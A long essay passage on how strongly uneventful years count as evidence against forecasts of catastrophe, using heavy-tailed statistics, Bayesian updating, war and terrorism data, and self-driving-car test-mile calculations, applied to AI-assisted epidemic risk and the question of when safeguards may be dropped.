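One worry about Alexander's argument is that someone who has predicted disaster every year for decades could always use it, by saying that the danger is still growing and that last year's warning described only a possibility. One reader asked how many harmless doses the patient would have to take before the doctor should admit to having been wrong.

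Scott Alexander anticipates this on Astral Codex Ten with a character, Penny Panic, who warns before every election that a Republican victory will end in dictatorship. Republicans win several times, and no dictatorship follows. Alexander says Penny can't use the doctor's defence, because there is no reason to think the chance of dictatorship rises with each election until it becomes certain. In contrast, a drug must become toxic at some dose, and an old man must eventually die. The defence works only for someone with a separate reason to expect the risk to rise.

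Alexander's other answer is that bold forecasts should lose our trust faster than cautious ones, as in the earlier comparison of epidemic forecasts. Suppose you think the chance of dictatorship per term is close to zero, Penny says 90%, and you initially think she is as likely to be right as you are. Your combined estimate starts at 45% and should fall to 0.09% after three terms without a dictatorship.

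A comment on the post, apparently by Alexander, applies this to events that seem inevitable. If Fidel Castro had lived to 110, that would have been hardly any reason to doubt that he was mortal, but by 150 it would have been time to consider other explanations. Even the theory that everyone dies makes predictions, so a long enough life would be strong evidence against it.

These answers meet the objection that the argument can explain away any number of uneventful years, provided that the person giving the warning states some numbers in advance. Otherwise, they can wait for the results and choose a risk curve that fits. Life tables show how an old man's risk of death rises with age. As another reader pointed out, nothing similar exists for AI, and it isn't even clear whether we should expect the danger to rise with time, computing power or the quantity of training data.

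A 2005 survey about nuclear attack shows how to test a warning fairly. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) collected the opinions of 85 security experts. Their median estimate for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. No nuclear attack took place in those ten years. That outcome had an 80% chance under the median forecast and a 100% chance under a forecast of zero risk, so it favors the zero-risk forecast over the experts' by 1.25 to 1.

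The experts who gave the highest estimates did worse. Nine of the 82 who answered the five-year question put the chance of an attack at 50% or more, so five years without one counted against their forecasts by at least 2 to 1. The group's median estimate for ten years was exactly double its median for five, which implies a roughly steady risk. An expert who gave the median answers and later explained the lack of attacks by saying that the danger had been growing all along would have been replacing their original forecast.

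Katja Grace, an AI researcher who writes the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, would like to see more scoring of this kind. Grace argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth raising up to ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one attack. Most good warnings about unlikely disasters should therefore fail to come true. But Grace doesn't want this argument to excuse any number of false alarms, and suggests keeping detailed records of what people and movements predicted.

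Records of predictions about AI danger might be hard to assemble. When a reader of Astral Codex Ten asked for an example of such a prediction that had turned out to be false, a critic of the post admitted to having assumed that there were some. Many of the warnings people remember were proposals for rules that would apply at a certain level of computing power, and they can't be scored because they didn't include a probability.

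The same critic's stronger complaint is that some of Alexander's examples assume what is in dispute. Everyone agrees that a large enough dose of any drug is toxic, but people disagree about whether AI will become catastrophically dangerous. Alexander anticipates this objection, saying it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists by 2500. The part about hacking is hard to dispute after the events of summer 2026.

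But even if some future AI is bound to be dangerous, a particular trigger may still be in the wrong place. After the first dose, the doctor in the story says that 100 mg was evidently safe and moves the warning up to 250 mg. If we follow the doctor's example, we should raise a capability trigger once models have passed it safely, and test carefully before each further step. Alexander's argument supports caution about the next model much more than it supports keeping an old trigger.

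The doctor can move the warning to a higher dose because the drug acts quickly. If the drug damaged the liver five years after the patient took it, an uneventful week would be no reason to call 100 mg safe, and the patient might reach 1,000 mg before the first symptoms appeared. Similarly, new AI models come out every few months, while an attacker may need a year or more to prepare. A year after one model's release, several stronger ones are available, and we still have little idea whether the first was safe.

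## Why rare, very large losses make short quiet periods uninformative

The calculations so far count catastrophes regardless of size, so an epidemic that kills 101,000 people and one that kills 100 million each count as one event. In some kinds of disaster, a few very large events cause most of the deaths. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Much of the expected harm comes from events too rare to appear in a short record, so a few quiet years are a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

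### Power-law tails

The simplest heavy tail is a power law. If events that kill at least x₀ people happen λ(x₀) times a year, then events that kill at least x people happen at a rate of

λ(x) = λ(x₀) × (x/x₀)^(−α)

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. An event at least ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, so a small α means a heavy tail.

Few quantities in daily life follow a power law. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, imagine that Americans' heights followed one, with roughly the same average as now. Nearly 60,000 people would then be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

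Clauset and colleagues fitted power laws to terrorist attacks since 1968. Their exponent of 2.38 for deaths describes attacks of exactly a given size. Subtracting one gives 1.38, the exponent for attacks of at least that size. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 wars and other conflicts of the last 2,000 years, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC.

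| Events | Source | α | How much rarer an event ten times as large is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, by deaths | Clauset and colleagues | 1.38 | 24 times |
| Chemical and biological attacks, by deaths and injuries | Clauset and colleagues | 0.5 | 3 times |
| Wars, by deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 5 times |
| Epidemics, by deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 4 times |

These differences in α greatly change the estimated rate of very large attacks. Suppose that attacks of some kind that kill at least ten people happen once a year. A threshold of 100,000 deaths is 10,000 times as high. If α is 0.5, attacks above that threshold are 100 times as rare, so their rate is 1% a year. If α is 1.4, they are about 400,000 times as rare, so their rate is about 2.5 in a million a year. Two people could agree about every small attack on record and still disagree this much about the rate of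 large ones.

The value of 0.5 for chemical and biological attacks comes from only 19 events and has a standard error of 0.2. Changing α by one standard error turns the 1% in the example into 6% or 0.16%. The estimate also counts injured people, who greatly outnumber the dead in such attacks. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the largest event in the data, killed 14 people but is recorded as 5,012 casualties, a number that Clauset and colleagues note is itself too high.

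*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses this exponent to estimate the chance of far larger disasters. Assuming one biological attack a year and an α of 0.5, it calculates a 0.0014% yearly chance that an attack kills more than five billion people, though it calls this extrapolation "naive". On the same assumptions, the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is 0.3%, the same as the median expert's estimate for human-caused epidemics. The match is probably a coincidence, because many of the casualties used to estimate the exponent were injuries rather than deaths.

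### Learning about large events from small ones

Seismologists can use small earthquakes to study large ones because, as *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) explains, earthquake sizes follow a power law and the same physical processes produce both. If AI-assisted attacks were similar, we could learn about catastrophic attacks from small ones, without waiting for a catastrophe.

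By the rule of three, three years without an attack that kills at least ten people put an upper bound of one a year on such attacks. If α is 0.5, the bound on attacks that kill at least 100,000 people is a hundredth of that, or 1% a year. Getting the same bound directly would take 300 years without one of those larger attacks. In general, T years without an attack of size x₀ or larger give the same bound on attacks of size x or larger as T × (x/x₀)^α years without one of those larger attacks.

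This would make even the short quiet period since April 2025 informative. If the rate of catastrophic epidemics is either 0.3% or 1.5% a year, and death tolls follow a power law with α = 0.5, then ten-death biological attacks should happen either 0.3 or 1.5 times a year. Seeing none in 1.6 years would favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1. The absence of catastrophic epidemics alone favours it by only 1.02 to 1.

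But this reasoning already fails for the years before AI could help. At the experts' background rate of 0.3%, the same power law predicts a biological attack that kills at least ten people about every three years. No publicly known biological attack has killed that many in the 25 years since the anthrax letters of 2001. If that prediction were right, the chance of such a long gap would be less than one in a thousand. The experts' estimate may be far too high, the tail may be even heavier than α = 0.5, or catastrophic epidemics may not belong on the same curve as small attacks, in which case the 7 to 1 figure is worthless. The experts were also counting accidents, which a curve for attacks leaves out.

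Even when large and small events share a cause, we need to know how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, and used the remaining attacks to estimate the chance of at least one attack of that size in those forty years.

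Clauset and Woodard tried a power law and two other curves that fall faster for very large attacks. The data could not show which of the three fit best, and the estimated chance of an attack as large as September 11 ranged from 11% with a log-normal curve, one of the alternatives, to 35% with one version of the power law. They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, and that large and small attacks may well have similar causes. This is decent evidence that, in ordinary terrorism, we can learn about large attacks from small ones.

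The largest remaining attack had killed about 500 people, so the curves had to extend to only five or six times that number. To get from ten deaths to 100,000, we would have to extend them by a factor of 10,000, and they would disagree far more.

Waiting would not settle the disagreement quickly either. Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021. Assuming terrorism stayed at its 2007 level, they got 19% from the log-normal curve and 46% from the power law. Ten years without such an attack would therefore be only 1.5 times as likely under the log-normal forecast as under the power-law forecast.

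The number of smaller attacks affected the forecasts more. With a fifth as many attacks, the forecasts fell to between 4% and 12%, and with five times as many, they rose to between 64% and 94%. People can count smaller attacks every year, so they would learn more about the coming decade from that count than from whether a huge attack had occurred.

Nobody is sure why the sizes of terrorist attacks follow a power law. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes two explanations. In one, states and terrorists compete over which planned attacks go ahead. In the other, terrorist cells merge and break up, and larger cells carry out deadlier attacks. Neither process has an obvious counterpart in how a virus spreads.

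### Epidemics spread by themselves

The number of people a bomb or a poison can kill depends on how much of it there is and who is nearby, while an epidemic's size depends mainly on R₀, the average number of people each infected person infects at the start. In a simple model from *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020), an outbreak stays small if R₀ is below 1. If R₀ is above 1, it either dies out early by luck or keeps growing until something stops it. Outbreak sizes follow a power law, with α = 0.5, only when R₀ is exactly 1.

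With an R₀ of 0.5, for example, an outbreak that starts with one person infects two people on average, including the first. With an R₀ of 2, a simple version of the model gives a one-in-five chance that the outbreak dies out. Otherwise, the number of new cases roughly doubles with each round of infection and passes 100,000 in about seventeen rounds. Medium-sized outbreaks are rare, so a virus that could cause a catastrophe wouldn't first cause a series of ten-death outbreaks that could warn people.

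Corral also suggests why real epidemics might follow a power law anyway. When deaths mount, people stay home and governments impose controls, which can lower the infection rate to about one new case per infected person. The outbreak then behaves roughly as if R₀ were 1. Corral considers this explanation plausible but highly idealised.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. A single curve with an α of 0.71 fits their intensity, measured as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, over almost four orders of magnitude. The number of new epidemics each year varied ninefold over the same period. The shape of the tail may therefore be steadier than the rate of new epidemics, and someone who assumed a constant rate would misjudge the risk even with the right α.

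Corral doubts that the data on total deaths can establish a power law. Cirillo and Taleb's list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and leaves out at least ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. A log-normal curve fits the list as well as a power law does. The estimated α rises from 0.34 to above 1 as the analysis is limited to larger and larger epidemics. Under a true power law, it would stay roughly the same.

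Even a reliable curve for natural epidemics might not fit deliberate ones. Righetti points out that attackers may choose the virus that is easiest to make, which isn't necessarily the deadliest. But attackers are trying to cause harm, so the mildest outcomes should be less common than in nature.

For deliberate epidemics, a better small event to watch for would be a released virus that fails to spread widely. Righetti estimates that a released virus has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. If that is right, there should be about four failed releases for every such epidemic, and a year without any release would provide about as much evidence as five years without an epidemic. This fivefold gain is much smaller than the hundredfold gain in the earlier example, and it depends on people noticing the failed releases. Hospital staff might mistake a few influenza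 cases caused by a release for ordinary ones.

### Why the average loss is larger than it looks

A quiet record can also mislead people about the average loss. If α is 0.5, attacks that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people are about a third as common as those that kill between 100 and 1,000, but they kill ten times as many people on average. They therefore add about three times as much to the average yearly toll, and each further tenfold range adds about three times as much as the one before. If α is 1, every range adds the same amount. If α is above 1, each range adds less than the one before, so small and medium-sized attacks cause most of the deaths.

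If α is 1 or less, these steps add up to an infinite average. The real average is finite because deaths can't exceed the world's population. The next table is based on one attack a year that kills at least ten people, with deaths per attack capped at the world population of eight billion.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year from all attacks | About 570,000 | 35 |
| Average deaths a year from attacks that kill fewer than 100,000 | About 1,000 | 34 |

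A century without a large attack has a 37% chance of occurring. If α is 1.4, a historian who lived through such a century would estimate average annual deaths almost correctly. If α is 0.5, the same historian would estimate about 1,000 deaths a year when the true average was 570 times that.

The average of 570,000 deaths a year should not be treated as a forecast. About half of it comes from attacks that kill everyone on Earth, which the formula implies would happen once every 28,000 years because it extends the same straight line all the way to that death toll. If no attack could kill more than 100 million people, the average would fall to about 63,000. Records of small attacks don't help us choose between these limits.

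Cirillo and Taleb developed a method for estimating the average when a tail is this heavy but has a limit. They fit the tail on a transformed scale that has no upper limit, then convert the result back so that no event can kill more than the world's population. They call the estimated average the "shadow mean" because it isn't directly visible in the data. For epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, they found a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For wars above a similar threshold, with deaths scaled to today's population, the shadow mean was 37 million and the recorded average was 18 million.

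Both results depend on the power law, which Corral disputes for epidemics. It is easier to defend the claim that a short record's average is usually too low when the tail is heavy, because most short records contain none of the largest events. According to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), when the tail is as heavy as that of pandemics, the mean is so far out in the tail that people almost never observe it.

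### What ten quiet years do to the expected toll

Righetti estimates expected deaths from lone-wolf epidemics at 2,000 a year without AI's help and 14,000 with it. These figures are averages over most years, when nobody would die, and very occasional years when millions would.

Someone who thinks the two estimates equally likely to be right should expect 8,000 deaths a year. Suppose ten years then pass without an epidemic. The yearly chance of one is 0.15% under the lower estimate and 1.0% under the higher, so the likelihood ratio of the higher estimate to the lower is exp(−0.085), or 0.92. The probability that the higher estimate is right falls from 50% to about 48%, and the expected toll falls to about 7,750 deaths a year, although the recorded toll for those ten years is zero.

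Suppose a safeguard could remove all the extra danger from AI. It would save an expected 6,000 lives a year at the start and 5,750 after the ten quiet years. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, following a US government figure, so the safeguard would be worth $52.5 billion a year at first and $50.3 billion later. For someone who considers just these two estimates, the ten quiet years should change the decision only if the safeguard costs between $50.3 billion and $52.5 billion a year.

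The expected death toll depends much more on the assumed size of the largest epidemics than on whether ten years pass quietly. Righetti compares several sources on how many people an epidemic kills once it has taken off, and most of the averages fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Leaving them out would therefore cut the expected toll by more than half, whereas ten quiet years cut it by 3%. The forecasters in Righetti's survey thought human-caused epidemics that large were far less likely than the history of natural ones implies, which is a reason to take the lower figures seriously.

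Cirillo and Taleb think policy should not be based on averages when tails are this heavy. They cite Dutch engineers, who used statistics on the highest sea levels, rather than typical ones, to decide how strong to build the dykes. The engineers did not need to wait for a run of floods to justify building them. But they had long records of high water, and no comparable record exists for AI-assisted attacks.

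### Whether such estimates should guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on such estimates. The essay is about human extinction, but much of its argument applies to any catastrophe without close precedents. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with similar past cases, a tested theory or a good track record, and the essay argues that AI forecasters have none of these. Asteroids are an exception in the essay, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extend the pattern to large ones.

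The essay's most original argument is that forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers can still have excellent track records. If one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with confidence that the first was better. When billions of lives are at stake, even a guess of 1% can seem to justify stopping AI development, so the essay argues that governments need much better evidence before they restrict what people can do.

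Corral's estimates for COVID-19 show how unreliable expected death tolls can be. When the pandemic had killed about a million people, Corral calculated its expected final toll in three ways. A simple average of past epidemics that had reached that size gave 21 million deaths, a log-normal curve gave 109 million, and a power law with an α below 1 gave infinity. Righetti uses a figure of about 20 million excess deaths for the pandemic, which is close to the simple average, but a single case can't establish which method is best.

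Records of rare human acts can also mislead people into thinking there is no danger. According to *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next forty years. Assassins killed three in that time. The forecaster's mistake would have been to treat 75 quiet years as proof of a zero rate. By the rule of three, those years were compatible with a rate as high as 1.6 assassinations per forty years, which would give about a one-in-five chance of three or more in the next forty.

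A reader of the essay on AI replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. The essay recommends policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

The reader is right about this, but the essay's objection still counts against expensive measures. A halt to training has large and certain costs, and its benefits could vary enormously with α, which nobody has measured for this kind of attack. Screening DNA orders costs far less, so it could be worthwhile even if the largest epidemics are much rarer than Righetti assumes.

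## How long a quiet period must last

To say how long a quiet period must last, we first have to say how strong we want the evidence to be. Call the required likelihood ratio K. If K is 10, the quiet has to be ten times as probable under the lower hazard rate as under the higher one. With constant rates λa and λb, where λa is the higher, the ratio in favour of the lower rate after T quiet years is exp((λa − λb)T). Setting this equal to K and taking logarithms gives

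T = ln K / (λa − λb)

The experts' rates were 1.5% a year with the dangerous capability and 0.3% without it, a difference of 0.012 a year. It would take about 192 quiet years (ln 10 / 0.012) for the evidence to favor the lower rate by 10 to 1.

| Yearly chances compared | Years to 2 to 1 | Years to 3 to 1 | Years to 10 to 1 | Years to 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% and 0.3% (expert survey) | 58 | 92 | 192 | 250 |
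| 1.0% and 0.15% (Righetti's central estimates) | 82 | 129 | 271 | 352 |
| 13% and 0.15% (top of Righetti's range with AI) | 5 | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| 50% and 0.3% (a very bold forecast) | 1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

For the last two rows, we first have to convert the yearly chance into a hazard rate. A 13% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year corresponds to a rate of −ln(0.87), or 0.139 per year. At a yearly chance of 1.5%, the conversion would change the answer by only about 1%.

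Someone who starts at even odds will be 67% confident in the lower rate when the evidence favors it 2 to 1, 75% at 3 to 1, 91% at 10 to 1 and 95% at 20 to 1. The quiet period must last longer if the danger starts late, and can be much shorter if the danger grows quickly.

Even if the capability is harmless, a human-caused epidemic of this size might occur during such a long wait. At the background rate of 0.3% a year, the chance of 192 years without one is 56%. A single epidemic would be five times as probable at a rate of 1.5% a year as at 0.3%, so it would cancel the evidence from 134 quiet years (ln 5 / 0.012).

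Waiting to find out would also do great harm if the capability is dangerous. At an annual risk of 1.5%, we should expect about three catastrophic epidemics in 192 years, compared with 0.6 at the background rate.

### Choosing the strength of evidence

The right value of K depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a government is considering whether to drop a safeguard. Let L be the net loss from dropping it if the capability is dangerous, and C the loss from keeping it if the capability is harmless. Dropping it is the better choice when

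P(harmless) × C > P(dangerous) × L

This is the same as requiring the odds that the capability is harmless to be greater than L/C. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the government needs a likelihood ratio of at least

K = (L/C) / (prior odds that the capability is harmless)

Righetti put the cost of the extra danger from AI at about $100 billion a year. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion a year and would remove all of that danger. Dropping the safeguard by mistake would cost $100 billion and save $10 billion, so L is $90 billion. Keeping it by mistake would waste $10 billion. If the government starts at even odds, K is 9, and with Righetti's central rates the wait is about 260 years.

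| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Required K | Quiet years needed before dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 99 | About 540 |
| $10 billion | 9 | About 260 |
| $30 billion | 2.3 | About 100 |
| $45 billion | 1.2 | About 24 |
| $50 billion or more | 1 or less | None |

At even odds, a safeguard that costs more than $50 billion a year wouldn't have been worth adopting. One that costs slightly less might stop being worthwhile after a few quiet years. A cheap one should stay in place for centuries if quiet years are the only new evidence.

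Prior odds affect the required quiet period as much as costs do. A government that thought the capability was nine times as likely to be harmless as dangerous could drop the $10 billion safeguard immediately. If it thought the capability was nine times as likely to be dangerous as harmless, it would need a K of 81, which would take about 517 quiet years.

These calculations treat both losses as yearly amounts that stop when the government changes its mind. But some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, are permanent. If better evidence is likely to arrive soon, it makes sense to demand a higher K before a permanent step, because the only loss from waiting is the delay.

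Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, describe a similar choice for self-driving cars. Wrongly concluding that the cars are safer than human drivers puts lives at risk, while wrongly concluding the opposite delays a technology that could save lives. Researchers commonly use confidence levels of 95% or 99%, but Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components.

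We can convert these levels into values of K by comparing a given hazard rate with a rate of zero. A K of 20 corresponds to 95% confidence, a K of 100 to 99%, and a K of 2 to 50%. The rule of three is therefore the waiting-time formula with λb set to zero and K set to 20, since ln 20 is almost exactly 3.

Someone watching several dangers at once needs to wait longer. Colombi and colleagues discuss a standard correction that replaces ln K with ln(MK) when there are M possible events and none has been seen. For 95% confidence about all five of a set of five dangers, ln 20 becomes ln 100, which makes the wait 54% longer. They point out that it isn't valid to see which events don't occur and then correct only for those.

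### When the hazard rate is uncertain

The waiting-time formula compares two exact rates, but nobody who worries about AI and epidemics is certain that the rate is either 1.5% or 0.3%. A more realistic prior spreads the probability over many rates. The usual choice is a Gamma distribution, in which the probability density of a rate λ is proportional to

λ^(k−1) × exp(−βλ)

The average rate is k/β. A smaller k, with the average held fixed, means more uncertainty. To update on T quiet years, we multiply the density by exp(−λT), the chance of that much quiet at rate λ. The result has the same form, with β + T in place of β, so the average after T quiet years is

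average rate = k / (β + T)

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful interpretation of β. A person with this prior trusts their initial average as much as one calculated from β years of observation. Ten more years therefore make little difference if β is 333, but they matter if it is 33.

A prior with k = 0.5 and an average of 1.5% a year has a β of about 33. It is wide, with a 5% chance that the rate is below 0.006% and a 5% chance that it is above 5.8%. After ten quiet years, the average falls to 0.5/43.3, or 1.15%. The next table shows how much the answer depends on k.

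| k | Middle 90% of the prior | Average at the start | After 1.6 quiet years | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.006% to 5.8% | 1.5% | 1.43% | 1.15% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.08% to 4.5% | 1.5% | 1.46% | 1.30% | 0.86% |
| 5 | 0.6% to 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.49% | 1.46% | 1.30% |

Ten quiet years lower the average by almost a quarter for the most uncertain person in the table, but by only 3% for the most confident one. Even a short quiet period can therefore be useful evidence for an uncertain person, because it counts most against the very high rates that such a person takes seriously.

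In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the 75th-percentile forecast was 200 times the 25th. In a Gamma prior with k = 0.5, the 75th-percentile rate is only 13 times the 25th. Disagreement between people isn't the same as one person's uncertainty, but the spread in the survey suggests that a prior with k = 0.5 is not unreasonably wide.

Even so, 1.6 quiet years lower the average only from 1.5% to 1.43% under this prior. Halving it takes β years, or 33.

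The benefit of waiting also shrinks with time. Under the same prior, the first ten quiet years take 0.35 percentage points off the average and the next ten take off 0.22. *Black Swans in Astronomical Data* (Kipping, 2021) studies a related problem, in which astronomers have seen a strange event once and keep watching for another. It calculates how much they learn per hour of unsuccessful watching about the event's rate. This peaks when they have watched for about twice as long as the first event took to appear, and then declines. They might reasonably stop then, although there is a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing in that time even if the event does recur.

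### A trial compared with quiet years

We can use the same kind of prior to compare waiting with an experiment. Suppose someone has a Gamma prior with k = 0.5 and an average of 0.3% a year, so β is 167. To lower the average to 0.2%, β + T has to reach 250, which takes about 83 quiet years. The median forecast in the survey by Parry and colleagues also fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the eight-week laboratory trial of novices.

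Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell further, from 0.18% to 0.10%. With k = 0.5, lowering an average by that much would take about 222 quiet years.

These comparisons are only illustrations, because the forecasters' figures were group medians, whereas the calculation follows one person's average. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, and their second answers were closer together.

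We can also compare the trial with quiet years without relying on forecasters. The trial's result was evidence of about 40 to 1 against the hypothesis that AI made novices five times as likely to complete the core tasks. It would take 307 quiet years to provide equally strong evidence against a fivefold increase in the hazard rate, from 0.3% to 1.5% per year. These hypotheses are different, since AI could raise the hazard rate without helping novices. But the trial provided far more evidence about the danger from novices than any quiet period we could expect to see.

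A trial can also warn us before anyone is hurt. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if half the participants with AI completed the tasks in a later trial. The median estimate rose to 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded. If we assume that the hazard rate is constant, quiet years can only lower our estimate of it, and watching for catastrophes can raise the estimate only after one happens.

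### The long peace after 1945

Historians and political scientists have a similar problem with war. There have been fewer large wars between countries since 1945 than in the decades before. Some researchers think the world has become fundamentally more peaceful, while others suspect the decline is just luck.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between countries that began from 1823 to 2003. It classes the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

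To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates of the wars but drawing each war's size at random from the historical list. The danger of large wars never changed in these simulations, yet 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

Clauset then asked how much longer the peace would have to last. He simulated new wars after 2003 at the historical rate of one every 1.91 years, and compared these futures with one in which the post-war pattern continued, with a large war every 12.8 years. The peaceful pattern had to continue for about 100 years before 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than it did. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years.

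The wait is long partly because the post-war peace includes some large wars. Over the whole record, there was a large war about every 7.5 years. A gap of 12.8 years without one favours the lower post-war rate by about 2 to 1, but the next large war then favours the old rate by 1.7 to 1, which cancels most of the gain. A complete absence of large wars would be stronger evidence, but Clauset found that it would shorten the wait by only a few decades. It is also no longer possible, because the war that began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is large by this definition.

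The same thing would happen if we judged the danger from AI by a lower rate of serious incidents rather than by their absence. Each incident would offset part of the evidence from the quiet period before it. More frequent incidents would still help, because there would be more to count.

Not everyone accepts Clauset's reading of the peace. According to a post from the University of Oslo, it might take Clauset another hundred years to agree with Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), a study of wars from 1816 to 2007, found that wars had not become more severe despite strong population growth. It also notes that Clauset's conclusion conflicts with other work that found a downward trend.

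An important part of this dispute is whether to adjust for population. Clauset used raw death counts, arguing that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Because the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it would nearly always make violence seem to decline. People who disagree about this adjustment could also disagree about whether the same peaceful century was long enough.

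Clauset allows that the risk of war may have fallen after 1945, but thinks the change can't have been dramatic. Clauset also told Nautilus that a model that included where countries fought, who was fighting and why might shorten the wait of 100 to 140 years somewhat. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence about who is trying to cause harm, what they can do and what stops them.

### Test miles for self-driving cars

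Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This distance is ln 20 divided by the 2013 death rate, which is the waiting-time formula with miles in place of years.

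A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. The international standard ISO 21448 uses the same calculation for test drives, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. The tester has to fix the distance in advance, because extending the drive after an accident until the average looks acceptable would raise the chance of passing an unsafe car.

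A quiet period also has to include the conditions in which harm might occur. Just as a million miles on dry, empty roads wouldn't establish that a car is safe in snow, years in which only a few trusted people could use an AI model are weak evidence about what would happen if everyone could.

The required distances are much longer in practice because real cars have accidents. If self-driving cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. The fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. If the improvement were only 5%, the distance would be 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence.

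They also noted that the rate used for comparison changes over time. Deaths on American roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the rate self-driving cars have to beat has been falling. Over the 92 years needed to reach 3 to 1 in the expert survey's example, the background rate of human-caused epidemics could change far more than that, and we would no longer know what rate to compare the quiet period with.

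When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reached 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation, which applies only if nobody has died in a crash over those miles.

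The evidence on less severe crashes is already strong. Waymo reports that in 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, about 2.3 million miles should typically provide evidence of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

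So researchers got useful answers in a few years because they studied common events and the difference was large. These results still have limits. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Waymo can use minor crashes to learn about serious ones, because the two are alike in many ways, and it can gather miles faster by putting more cars on the road. Both advantages are harder to use with epidemics. Small biological attacks may reveal little about catastrophic epidemics. We also have only one world to observe, and it would be wrong to want more attempted attacks in order to learn the hazard rate sooner.

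According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), companies commonly introduce a new type of self-driving car on a small scale and expand if there are no surprises. AI developers can do the same to limit the harm if they are wrong about safety. For catastrophic epidemics, though, a few uneventful months would be almost no evidence that the next stage was safe.

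### Software that has never failed

Engineers have an even harder version of the problem with software that controls aircraft or nuclear plants. Such software may have to be so reliable that nobody expects to see it fail. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such reliability because it would take impractically long.

Aviation authorities, for example, want catastrophic failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. That is about 340,000 years for one computer running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand of them.

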